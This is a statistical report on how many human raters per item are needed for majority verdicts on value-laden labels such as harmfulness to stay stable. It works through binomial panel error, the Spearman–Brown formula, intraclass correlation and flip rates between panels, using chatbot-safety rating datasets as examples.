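# How many raters per item stable value-laden verdicts require

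## Raters, verdicts and what it means for a verdict to be stable

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what those systems produce, such as whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, offensive or morally acceptable. The companies use these labels to train the system, to test it, or to check a second AI model that does the judging automatically. People often disagree on such questions, so an answer's label depends partly on who read it. The usual remedy is to ask several people and use the majority verdict. The question is then how many people are needed before that verdict stops depending on which people were asked.

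Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are about to fast for five days and asks how to get through it. The chatbot lists ways to stay hydrated and adds that they should see a doctor if they feel faint. Suppose also that 60% of the adults in some country would call this answer harmful, because it helps someone do a risky thing, and 40% would not, because the user had already decided to fast and is now a little safer. If a company picks three of these adults at random and takes a majority vote, all three will say "harmful" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, and exactly two will say it with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. The vote therefore comes out "harmful" about 65% of the time. The other 35% of the time it comes out "not harmful", the label most adults reject, even though no rater has made a mistake.

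The fasting answer is the *item*. A person who gives one judgement on it is a *rater*, and the three raters together are a *panel*. The *rater population* is the adults of the country, from whom the raters are drawn and whose views the label should represent. The *support rate*, written p, is the share of that population that would give the item a particular label, here 0.6 for "harmful". The *population majority* is the label that more than half of the population would give. The *verdict* is the single label assigned to the item, by the panel's majority vote unless otherwise stated. A verdict is stable to the extent that a second panel from the same population would reach it too. The verdict on the fasting answer is not very stable, since two panels of three would disagree a little under half the time. An item like this, with a support rate near one half, is a *close item*.

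*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of chatbot conversations with safety ratings. In conversations of up to five turns, people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters judged the last turn, answering "no", "yes" or "unsure" to questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation and similar problems. In the smaller of the two sets, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. Such large panels are very rare, and Aroyo and colleagues report that most annotation tasks use three to five raters per conversation. The recruiters aimed for equal numbers in twelve groups by age and race, so the raters do not quite represent the American public. A support rate is always specific to a population, so changing how raters are recruited can change the rate even when the item stays the same.

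### What makes a judgement value-laden

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, contrasts asking whether a photograph contains a bird, where a single correct label makes sense, with asking "Is this comment toxic?", where it often does not. Part of the difference lies in the words. Philosophers distinguish thin evaluative terms, such as "right" and "bad", from thick ones, which describe and evaluate at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* lists "kind", "selfish" and "cruel" as thick. *Making Intelligence* (2022), which applies the idea to machine-learning benchmarks, uses the example of "health", which describes an organism's state and also marks that state as desirable. "Harmful" and "offensive" work in the same way. A judgement is value-laden when raters can agree on the facts and still disagree on the evaluation. For example, two raters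 can agree on everything the fasting answer contains, and on how likely the user is to faint, and still differ over whether helping was worse than refusing.

A rating task does not always determine whether its items have right answers. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform whose moderators must decide whether posts are "dehumanizing". The platform may hold that its written policy gives every post a right answer, in which case disagreement only shows that a post is hard to judge. Or it may treat the policy as guidance and use raters to measure the share of people who find a post dehumanizing, so that a post is somewhat dehumanizing if 60% of raters find it so and very dehumanizing if 90% do.

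Better-qualified raters do not necessarily help. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach reliable consensus on whether AI replies were therapeutically appropriate, which the study attributes to the psychiatrists' norms and clinical frameworks.

### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement has nothing to do with values. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish operational failures, where raters misunderstand or botch the task, from ambiguity in the instructions and from real differences in what people value. They fitted a small set of rules to each DICES rater's labels and compared it with rules fitted to the labels of safety experts. Some raters had marked a conversation unsafe whenever the *user* wrote something harmful, although the task was to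 judge the chatbot's reply. Others had marked it unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the instructions left open whether changing the subject was good enough. Then there were differences between groups. In one conversation a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, and older raters were more likely to accept it. (Oesterling and colleagues make no causal claim about age here.)

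Adding raters has a different effect in each case. Random slips average out. If every rater of the fasting answer hits the wrong button one time in ten, the expected share of "harmful" labels falls from 60% to 58% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). That is still above half, so a large enough panel will find the population majority, but more raters are needed than if there were no slips.

This only works if the slips are independent and go both ways, and Resnick and colleagues note that this assumption often fails in practice. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of their 123 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. If the same proportion of raters had pressed "not harmful" on everything, the fasting answer's 60% would have fallen to 51%. A few more such raters would flip the majority, and recruiting more people of the same mix would only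 confirm the wrong result.

When instructions are unclear, a bigger panel gives a more precise estimate of how many people read the instructions each way. People rarely want that estimate, and the remedy is to rewrite the instructions.

Adding raters does not remove disagreement that comes from differences in values, but it does measure that disagreement more precisely. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) attributes much of the disagreement over hate speech and emotion to raters' own value systems. If 60% of people would support a verdict, a thousand raters will usually give a support rate within three percentage points of that, whereas three raters can only give 0, a third, two thirds or 1. The larger sample makes the majority verdict stable, although 40% of people still disagree with it.

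In practice the categories overlap. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a rule that AI outputs should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but anyone who tries to make it precise has to choose whose idea of brotherhood counts, so the ambiguity conceals a disagreement about values. Other papers use different categories. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) separates vague tasks from vague inputs, such as a post with a reclaimed slur, which could be hate speech or not, depending on who wrote it. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, list five sources of trouble, including raters who come from the wrong population for the task.

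An easy way to check whether a verdict was a slip or a conviction is to give the same rater the same item again some weeks later, because a conviction will probably recur and a slip probably won't. The check is imperfect, since a rater who misread the instructions is likely to misread them again. Researchers rarely run it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported doing so.

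### Stability and correctness

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability, which Harvey and colleagues describe as whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, which is whether it is correct. Raters can agree while all misreading the concept in the same way. For example, if most people in the population would judge the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply, every large panel will reach the same stable but wrong verdict.

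Verdicts on factual items can sometimes be checked. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, asked ten online workers what "president" meant in a sentence about the Egyptian president visiting Libya. Nine of the ten rejected the expert label, which identified him as the head of a company, and they were right. No such check exists for the fasting answer. The poll of the population comes out the same whether the 60% are correct, are mistaken about ethics, or are answering a question that has no correct answer.

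Some researchers doubt that a majority verdict is the right target. Resnick and colleagues argue for scoring an AI classifier against each rater separately on subjective questions and then averaging the scores. Part of their reason is that missing a comment that 90% of raters would flag seems worse than missing one that 60% would flag, but scoring against the majority label counts the two errors equally.

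This report is about stability, which the number of raters directly affects. Stability is a weaker property than correctness, but correctness requires it. If two panels from the same population reach opposite verdicts on the same item, at least one of them is wrong by any standard that allows only one right answer.

### Where the custom of three to five raters comes from

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) report that most researchers settle for one to five raters per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) trace the more specific habit of using three to five to the study by Snow and colleagues that asked about the Egyptian president. They add that the study was about machine learning, not its evaluation.

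Snow and colleagues tested whether labels from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, could replace expensive expert labels. They collected ten labels per item on five language tasks. In the task closest to a value judgement, workers rated news headlines from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and also scored how positive or negative each headline was. The 7,000 labels for this task cost two dollars. The researchers averaged the ratings of one to ten workers and correlated each average with expert ratings. On average, four workers did as well as one expert, but the number needed varied widely by emotion. Two workers were enough for anger and nine for surprise, while ten were not enough for fear.

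It takes four cheap raters together to agree with a group of experts about as well as one more expert would. This number is useful to someone who is buying training data and trusts the experts, but it is not an estimate of how many raters it takes for a second panel to return the same verdict.

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, assumed that every item has a true label and that each labeller finds it with some fixed probability. If that probability is 0.7, going from one labeller to three raises the accuracy of the majority label by about 0.1, which they considered well worth having for training. They expressly left aside how to assess a finished model when the labels themselves are uncertain, and they tested their own models on labels without errors. Their arithmetic also applies to value-laden items, but the minority labels have to be interpreted differently.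 With three labellers and a probability of 0.6, their majority formula gives 65%, the same figure as for the fasting answer. The other 40% of labels are errors in their model, whereas in the fasting case they are people's honest opinions.

### Verdicts, averages and rankings

How many raters are enough also depends on what the labels are for. The most demanding use is a separate verdict on each item. A moderation team needs this when it decides whether a particular post stays up. So does anyone building a *validation set*, a collection of human-labelled items used to check an AI system or an automated judge, if each label will be treated as the correct answer for its item. In these cases, good verdicts on other items do not make up for a bad verdict on a close one. Many current validation sets have only one to three raters per item.

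A stable average over many items is much easier to get than a stable verdict on each one. If 200 answers each have the same 60% support for a "harmful" label as the fasting answer, and a different rater judges each one, about 40% of the labels will contradict the population majority. Yet the overall share of "harmful" labels will land between 53% and 67% in about 95 out of 100 repetitions, because the effects of which rater judged which answer largely cancel out. This holds for the average of the raw ratings, but the share of items with a "harmful" verdict depends on panel size, even when the items and the population stay the same. About 65% of the items would get that verdict with panels of three, and practically all of them would with very large panels.

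Ranking two systems requires knowing only which is better, and that answer can be reliable even when both scores are rough. Pandita and colleagues simulated two models, one that drew its answers from the same distribution as the human raters and one that drew them from a distorted version of it, and looked for the smallest number of labels that would reliably tell the two apart. On data resembling DICES, 1,000 labels were enough when each model was scored by how often its majority label matched the human one, and one rater on each of 1,000 items worked best. When the score compared the full spread of opinion on each item, 500 labels were enough, but 80 raters per item worked best. Korn and Welty's warning that one to five raters are often too few applies to this second kind of comparison. For a model that only has to match the majority vote, they advise adding items before adding raters.

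## How the reliability of an average rating grows with the number of raters

On many tasks, raters score each item on a scale instead of answering yes or no, and researchers average the panel's scores. A formula more than a century old gives the exact reliability of these averages for a panel of any size, given the reliability of a single rater. It does not cover majority verdicts, but the reasoning behind it is the simplest explanation of why extra raters help.

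### Item value and rater noise

Suppose raters score a set of chatbot answers for harmfulness from 1 to 7. The average over all the answers and the whole rater population is 4, the population's average for the fasting answer is 5, and one particular rater gives that answer a 7. The 7 then has three parts: 4 for the overall average, 1 because people find this answer more harmful than most, and 2 because this rater is harsher on it than the population is. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, write this as

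xᵢⱼ = μ + φᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where xᵢⱼ is the rating of item i by rater j, μ is the overall average, φᵢ is the item's distance from that average, and εᵢⱼ is whatever is left over.

Statisticians call the leftover part noise, which is slightly misleading here because it includes the rater's general strictness and any sincere conviction about fasting that most people do not share, as well as slips of the finger. Similarly, the item's value (μ + φᵢ, or 5 for the fasting answer) is only the population's average opinion.

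Single-rater reliability, or ICC(1), compares the size of the two varying parts. (ICC stands for "intraclass correlation".) Let B be the variance of the item values, meaning their average squared distance from the overall average, and let W be the variance of the noise. Then

ICC(1) = B / (B + W)

If B is 1 and W is 4, ICC(1) is 0.2, so a fifth of the variance in individual ratings comes from differences between items. This is also the expected correlation between two raters who score the same items.

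### The Spearman–Brown formula

Now let k raters score each item. Every rater on the panel is looking at the same item, so averaging leaves the item's value alone. The noise shrinks. If the raters' noise is independent, the variances add up, and the sum of k noise terms has variance kW. Dividing a sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves W/k. The reliability of the average is therefore

ICC(k) = B / (B + W/k)

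and multiplying top and bottom by k, then dividing both by B + W, turns this into

ICC(k) = k·ICC(1) / (1 + (k − 1)·ICC(1))

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published in 1910 in neighbouring articles in the *British Journal of Psychology*. Psychologists usually meet it when predicting how much more reliable a test becomes as it gets longer, and Ellis (2023) presents it that way in *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms*. For ratings, raters take the place of test questions, and items take the place of the people who sit the test.

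ICC(k) is also the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate panels of k raters, so it measures stability in just the sense that matters here. To find how many raters a target reliability R requires, one solves for k:

k = R(1 − ICC(1)) / (ICC(1)(1 − R))

Reliability may be easier to understand as a ratio of item variance to noise variance. Averaging k raters multiplies this ratio by k. A reliability of 0.8 means a ratio of 4 to 1, and 0.9 means 9 to 1. When ICC(1) is 0.2, a single rater's ratio is 1 to 4, so it takes 16 raters to reach 0.8 and 36 to reach 0.9. Raising reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 always takes 2.25 times as many raters, whatever the ICC(1).

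| ICC(1) | Reliability with 3 raters | Reliability with 5 raters | Raters needed for 0.8 | Raters needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 36 | 81 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 3 | 6 |

The usual three to five raters reach a reliability of 0.8 only near the bottom of the table, where single raters are most reliable, and some value-laden tasks belong near the top. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI answers on eight aspects of safety and quality. Single-rater reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. By the formula, the average of the three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability between 0.22 and 0.56, and reaching 0.8 would take between 10 and 42 psychiatrists. In *Caption-Mediated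 Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), ratings of how safe a place looks imply an ICC(1) of about 0.13, so reaching 0.8 would take 26 raters per image.

Targets such as 0.8 are only conventions, and Wong and Paritosh leave open whether cutoffs devised for single raters should apply to averages. An average can have a high ICC(k) even when individual raters agree little. In the first row of the table, averages of 81 raters have a reliability of 0.9, although any two of those raters correlate at only 0.1. Wong and Paritosh therefore ask researchers to report both figures, one for the rating process and one for the averages that people use.

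### Testing the formula on word similarity

Wong and Paritosh tested the formula by collecting the same ratings twice for WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that researchers use to test whether software can tell how similar two words are. In the original study, the same 13 people rated every pair from 1 to 10, and later users of the dataset have relied only on the 13-person averages. Wong and Paritosh ran two replications on Mechanical Turk with the original instructions and 13 ratings per pair. The main change was a cap on how many pairs one person could rate, so different pairs had different raters.

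They then drew k ratings per pair at random from each replication, averaged them, and compared the two sets of averages, for every k from 1 to 13. Their measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With one rater per pair it was 0.574. With 13 it was 0.940. (Putting 0.574 into the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.946 for 13 raters.)

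They also tried the formula with much less data. They computed ICC(1) from two random ratings per pair from one replication, then extrapolated to 13 raters. The resulting curve closely followed the measured one throughout, although measuring reliability directly at k = 13 takes 26 ratings per pair. Two ratings per pair are enough because ICC(1) is a single number estimated from all 353 pairs. With far fewer pairs, the extrapolation would be much less dependable.

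Reliability cannot be estimated from one rating per item, however many items there are, because the spread of the data is then B + W and the two cannot be separated. *RAR^2* (2026), which deals with repeated yes/no verdicts by an AI judge, proves this for such verdicts by showing that, with one per item, the probability of the observed verdicts does not depend on the reliability.

For the original WordSim ratings, Wong and Paritosh calculated a reliability of 0.590 for a single rating, ICC(1), and 0.950 for the average of 13 ratings, ICC(13). The ratings cannot be replicated exactly twenty years later, but a bootstrap, which imitates a replication by resampling the existing ratings, gave 0.953 for the same average. Wong and Paritosh define k-rater reliability as the chance-corrected agreement between two independent sets of aggregated ratings. Unlike the ICC formula, which applies only to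 averages, this definition applies to any method of aggregation.

Word similarity is not a value judgement, and people who disagree about how similar "tiger" is to "cat" probably do not have different moral commitments. The single-rater reliability, near 0.6, is also about twice the best figure for the psychiatrists. The arithmetic is the same for any subject, but its assumptions might hold less well when values are involved.

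Facial attractiveness is a little closer to a value judgement. DeBruine and Jones (2018), in *How many raters do I need?*, repeatedly drew small panels from 2,513 people who had rated a set of faces. The median reliability, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.73 with 5 raters, 0.85 with 10 and 0.89 with 15. Applied to the 5-rater figure, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.84 for 10 raters and 0.89 for 15. This match is not very surprising, because alpha rests on assumptions much like the formula's. They also correlated each panel's averages with the averages of all 2,513 people, which is a more direct test. In theory that correlation should be the square root of the panel's reliability, or about 0.85, 0.92 and 0.94 for the three panel sizes. The medians were 0.87, 0.92 and 0.95.

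The square root of the reliability is the highest correlation with human averages that can be expected of an AI judge, even a perfect one. For the images in the pedestrian study, this ceiling is 0.366 with one rating per image, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. A judge with a correlation of 0.35 would therefore be close to perfect if it were compared with single ratings, but poor if it were compared with twenty-person averages.

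By chance, a panel's reliability can differ considerably from the median for its size. Among DeBruine and Jones's panels of five, 13% reached a reliability of 0.8, and about a tenth fell below 0.58. With ten raters, 82% reached 0.8, and with fifteen, nearly all did. A single small panel may therefore be noticeably more or less reliable than the formula predicts.

### Interchangeable raters

The derivation treats raters as interchangeable draws from one population. Textbooks often state a stricter condition, that every test question (here, every rater) must measure the same thing with the same amount of error. Ellis explains that random sampling can replace this condition. If raters are drawn at random from a large pool, the correlation between panels, taken across all possible panels, follows the formula exactly even when the raters differ, but the reliability of a particular panel may not.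 In Ellis's simulations, the formula tended to overestimate reliability when a short test measured several abilities. The rating equivalent would be a small panel whose members care about different things, such as one who looks for physical danger and another who looks for condescension.

Random sampling from the wrong pool is a more serious problem. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) looked at 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. For coherence, the reliability of the experts' averages was 0.79 and that of the crowdworkers' averages was 0.83. If both panels had come from one population, their averages should have correlated at about 0.81, but they correlated at 0.04. The results were similar for the other three qualities. The crowdworkers agreed well with each other, so they were not answering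 at random. Their ratings depended partly on which news article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system had written it, whereas the experts' ratings depended strongly on the system. The reason is unclear because the two groups also worked under different procedures. But a hundred more crowdworkers would have brought the reliability of the crowd average close to 1 without bringing that average any closer to the experts' average.

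Raters in a single pool can differ systematically too. Jafari and colleagues found gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale among three psychiatrists, one of whom put safety first while another cared more about keeping the patient engaged. Jafari and colleagues conclude that neither averaging nor adding raters can resolve such disagreement. Three psychiatrists are too few to give a stable average, but many more would still give one if each outlook is common in the profession, because any two large random samples would contain the outlooks in similar proportions.

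### Independent noise

Adding raters does not average out noise that they share, and this noise looks like agreement. If everyone on a panel picked up the same odd reading of the instructions in the same training session, their ratings will move together from item to item. The calculation will count that shared movement as B, even though a second panel with a different trainer would not reproduce it.

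The summary ratings contain a likely example. The experts rated in two rounds, and in the second they could see their peers' first-round scores. Narayanan quotes the dataset's reported agreement, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second. If one treats these as single-rater reliabilities, the formula gives 0.68 for three experts before they saw each other's scores and 0.88 after. Some of the gain may be real, because a rater who sees a surprising score might notice a mistake, but some is probably conformity, and three other experts who saw each other's scores could have settled on different ratings.

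In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), each participant judged a random 30 emotional scenarios. The researchers split each person's scenarios into two halves and checked whether the person departed from the consensus in the same way in both. These departures correlated at 0.659 between the halves, so much of what the model treats as noise was lasting differences between people. The formula can tolerate such differences as long as each item gets its own random draw of raters, because different people's peculiarities then affect different items. When the same five people rate the whole dataset, their peculiarities recur across items. If they happen to be relaxed about drugs, every drug-related answer will get a low harm score, and averaging over a hundred such answers will not help.

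### Equal noise on every item

In the usual ICC model, every item has the same noise variance. With yes/no ratings, this is true only if all the items are about equally divisive, because a single rating of an item with support rate p has noise variance p(1 − p). The variance is 0.24 for the fasting answer, which has 60% support, and about a fifth of that, 0.0475, for an answer that 95% of people find harmful.

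The formula still holds for the share of positive verdicts. *RAR^2* derives it by letting W be the average of p(1 − p) over the items and keeping the rest of the derivation the same. Kraemer (1979) had already derived an approximate version for large panels differently, in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*. So if ICC(1) is 0.4, the share of "harmful" votes among three raters has a reliability of 0.67, just as an average score would. This figure is for the set of items as a whole, and the share is more precise for items on which most raters agree than for items on which they are closely split.

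Unequal numbers of raters per item can cause larger errors. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, split the raters of several datasets in half and compared the actual correlation between the two halves with an ICC for averages. For speech clips with exactly eight ratings each, the two were close, at 0.80 and 0.82. For films, which had 5 to 583 ratings each, the ICC was 0.90 and the actual correlation was 0.73. Cumlin thinks the uneven number of ratings is the likely cause, since the ICC calculation assumes the same k for every item. The alternative measure in *Rho-Perfect* estimates the noise in each item's average from that item's own ratings, and it came to 0.72 for the films. It needs at least three ratings per item.

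### Why a required number of raters does not transfer

ICC(1) depends on the items as much as on the raters. If the items are similar, B is small, and reliability is low even if the raters are careful.

Two sets of yes/no items can need very different numbers of raters, even when the same people rate both with the same care. In the first set, half the items have a support rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1. The variance of the support rates is 0.16 and the average noise is 0.09, so ICC(1) is 0.64 and three raters are enough for a reliability of 0.8. In the second set, half the items have a support rate of 0.6 and half have 0.4. The variance is 0.01 and the average noise is 0.24, so ICC(1) is 0.04 and a reliability of 0.8 takes 96 raters. Three raters, enough for the first set, would be too few for these borderline items by a factor of more than thirty.

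Near-unanimous raters can also have low reliability. If every item had a support rate of 0.95, B would be zero, and so would ICC(1). *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) found a similar pattern when four raters tracked how AI models responded over time to a user's growing delusions. The agreement coefficient was 0.84 for one model, whose behaviour changed. It was close to zero or slightly negative for four models that never left the first stage of the rating scale, although the raters agreed most on these models.

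Rare labels have a similar effect. Kraemer considers a diagnostic test that is right 95% of the time, both for patients with a condition and for those without it. If 5% of patients have the condition, the reliability of a single test is only 0.448. If half of them had it, the same calculation would give 0.81. A harm-rating task in which few answers are harmful resembles the 5% case, and its low reliability may reflect the mix of answers more than the quality of the raters.

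Different parts of one dataset can need very different numbers of raters. Cumlin computed the correlation ceiling for 2,500 speech clips with five ratings each and got 0.954 for the whole set, 0.816 for the clean clips and 0.701 for clips with bursts of distortion. Squaring these gives reliabilities of 0.91, 0.67 and 0.49. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take 2 raters per clip for the whole set, about 10 for the clean clips and about 21 for the distorted ones. The clean clips presumably all sound fairly good, so raters have little difference in quality to detect.

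This also makes ICC(1) easy to inflate. Adding a few hundred obviously harmful and harmless answers to a dataset will raise both ICC(1) and the reported reliability of the averages, but the fasting answer's average rating will be as uncertain as before. Estimating ICC(1) from a pilot on the actual items, with at least two raters per item, is therefore safer than using a panel size from another study.

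### Averages and verdicts

The Spearman–Brown formula describes how well average ratings separate the items in a set. It does not give the chance that a new panel would change the verdict on any one item, and one cannot in general calculate the reliability of majority votes from ICC(1).

For a given number of raters, the reliability of an average rating depends only on the variances B and W, whereas the stability of majority verdicts depends on how many items have support rates close to one half. For example, the set in which half the items have a support rate of 0.6 and half have 0.4 has an ICC(1) of 0.04. So does a set in which 96% of the items split the population exactly in half and the other 4% are unanimous, half of them "harmful" and half "not harmful". With 101 raters per item, the vote shares in both sets have a reliability of 0.81, but two panels of that size would reach the same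 majority verdict on about 96% of the items in the first set and only about 52% in the second.

Wong and Paritosh wrote in 2022 that they knew of no coefficient for majority votes comparable to ICC(k), and they listed this as an open problem whose solution would be particularly useful to the field. Kraemer (1992), in *How many raters?*, had already compared the reliability of an averaged consensus with that of a yes/no consensus, for decisions such as whether to treat a patient. No general counterpart to the Spearman–Brown formula for majority votes appears to have come out since 2022, and current practice reflects the gap. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) bases its analyses on both panel averages and majority verdicts. It reports an ICC(k) of 0.802 for the averages, but for the choices behind the verdicts it reports the agreement between pairs of annotators, which is 72.1%, or 0.421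 after correction for chance. Pairwise agreement describes individual annotators, and the majority verdicts could be considerably more stable or only slightly more, depending on how many of the choices were close.

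## How often a majority verdict flips when the raters change

An item's support rate and the panel's size are enough to calculate exactly how often the panel's majority verdict will differ from the population's and how often a second panel will contradict that verdict. The calculation for a whole dataset also requires the distribution of support rates across items.

### The error of one panel

Suppose k raters are an independent random draw from a large population in which a share p would call the item harmful. The probability that exactly j of them call it harmful is

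C(k, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick j raters out of k. This is the binomial distribution, which also gives the number of heads in k tosses of a biased coin. If p is above one half, "harmful" is the population majority. If k is also odd, so that there are no ties, the panel gets the majority wrong when at most (k − 1)/2 raters say "harmful". The panel error, e, is the sum of the probabilities for j = 0, 1, and so on up to (k − 1)/2. (For items with p below one half, p and 1 − p swap places.)

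With three raters the sum has only two terms:

e = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)²

For the fasting answer this gives 0.352, the 35% calculated earlier. The error is 0.40 for a single rater and 0.317 for a panel of five, so using five raters instead of one removes only about a fifth of the error.

Extra raters improve the verdict slowly because they often change it for the worse. Suppose one person has judged the fasting answer and two more join. They change the verdict only if both disagree with the first rater. The first rater is in the minority 40% of the time, and both new raters then side with the majority with probability 0.36, so they change the verdict to the majority view 14.4% of the time. The first rater is in the majority 60% of the time, and both new raters then side with the minority with probability 0.16, so they change the verdict to the minority view 9.6% of the time. The net gain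 is 4.8 percentage points.

The same reasoning works for any odd panel. Two more raters matter only if the panel was one vote away from the opposite verdict, and on balance they reduce the error by

(2p − 1) · C(k, (k + 1)/2) · (p(1 − p))^((k + 1)/2)

This is positive whenever p is above one half, so each extra pair of raters reduces the error slightly, and the error approaches zero as the panel grows. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785 as a theorem about groups voting on questions that have a correct answer. Here the "correct" verdict is only the one most of the population would give.

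Closely split items gain little from each added pair of raters because the factor 2p − 1 is near zero for them. Near-unanimous items also gain little, because a single rater already gets them right. Going from one rater to three helps most when the support rate is near 0.8, where the error falls from 20% to 10.4%.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, study the same probability for labels that are either correct or incorrect. Their algebra shows that going from one rater to three multiplies the advantage over a coin toss by 1 + 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a single rater is right. This factor is never more than 1.5. For the fasting answer, a single rater is right 60% of the time, 10 points better than a coin toss, and a panel of three is right 64.8% of the time, 14.8 points better.

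If a coin toss settles ties, adding a fourth rater to a panel of three does not make its verdicts more accurate. The fourth vote matters only when it turns a 2–1 split into a tie, and it does this to correct verdicts exactly as often as to incorrect ones. Likewise, every even panel has the same error rate as the odd panel with one fewer rater.

### The flip rate between two panels

Two independent panels disagree when one matches the population majority and the other does not. If each panel has probability e of differing from that majority, the flip rate is 2e(1 − e), because either panel can be the one that differs. For the fasting answer, it is 48% with one rater per panel, 46% with three and 43% with five, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. With 25 raters per panel, it is still about 26%.

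When the panel error is small, the flip rate is nearly twice as large, because either panel could be wrong. A panel error of 5% gives a flip rate of 9.5%.

The flip rate is also easier to measure than panel error, because one can estimate it over many items just by comparing two sets of verdicts. Measuring panel error requires knowing the population majority, which takes a very large sample when the population is almost evenly split on an item.

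### How many raters one item needs

The share of "harmful" votes in a panel has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/k), and for all but small panels it roughly follows a normal distribution. The panel errs when this share falls below one half. For that to happen with only a small probability, p has to be z standard deviations above one half, where z is 1.645 if the acceptable panel error is 5%. Solving for k gives

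k ≈ z² · p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

The table compares this approximation, rounded to the nearest whole number, with exact binomial results.

| Support rate | Panel error, 3 raters | Panel error, 5 raters | Raters for an error near 5% (exact) | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8% | 0.9% | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 10.4% | 5.8% | 7 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 21.6% | 16.3% | 15 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 35.2% | 31.7% | 65 | 65 |
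| 0.55 | 42.5% | 40.7% | 269 | 268 |

"Near 5%" here means an error of 5.0% with 15 raters at a support rate of 0.7, and 5.1% with 65 raters at 0.6. Keeping the error strictly below 5% requires 17 and 67 raters, respectively. Accepting a panel error of 10% would require about 40% fewer raters on the close items, but the fasting answer would still need around 40 raters.

No single panel size works for every item, because the required number of raters roughly quadruples when the distance between the support rate and one half is halved. A support rate of 0.51 requires about 6,800 raters, more than many national opinion polls use. Researchers don't know an item's support rate before collecting ratings, so they can't use the table to choose the panel size in advance.

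If exactly half the population would call an item harmful, there is no population majority, so panel error is undefined. The flip rate is still defined, and it is 50% for every odd panel size. Even with about a million raters per panel, a second panel would be as likely to reverse the first panel's verdict as to confirm it. The share of raters calling the item harmful would be almost exactly one half in both panels, so the instability comes entirely from reducing the votes to a yes or a no.

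How much such flips matter depends on how the labels are used. If the aim is to overrule as few people as possible, a wrong verdict on a close item does little harm. On an item with 55% support, it overrules 55% of people instead of 45%, an extra 10% of the population. With three raters this happens 42.5% of the time, so the extra share overruled averages about 4 percentage points. The average is 7 points for the fasting answer and nearly 9 for an item with 70% support, even though the panel is wrong much less often. It then falls to about 2 points at 90% support. By this measure, a panel of three does worst on moderately divisive items. But when an AI judge is scored against majority labels, every flip counts equally.

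### From one item to a whole dataset

To predict how many verdicts in a dataset would flip, we have to average over its items, which requires an assumption about how their support rates are distributed. A common choice is the beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, set its shape. The mean is a/(a + b), and the larger a + b is, the more tightly the values cluster around the mean. If a and b are both 1, every support rate is equally common. If both are below 1, most items have support rates near 0 or 1 and few are close to an even split.

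The beta distribution also gives a simple expression for single-rater reliability. Write m for the mean support rate. The variance of individual yes/no ratings across the whole dataset is m(1 − m), and the variance of the support rates is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). ICC(1) is the variance of the support rates divided by the total variance:

ICC(1) = 1/(a + b + 1)

Kraemer derived this expression in 1979 for patients who differ in their probability of receiving a diagnosis. *Prediction Intervals for Overdispersed Binomial Endpoints* (Menssen and Rathjens, 2025) uses it in toxicology, where groups of untreated rats differ in how often they develop tumours. Each group corresponds to an item, and each rat to a rating.

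With this ICC(1), the Spearman–Brown formula shows that the reliability of a k-rater average is k/(k + a + b). Reliability therefore reaches one half when k = a + b.

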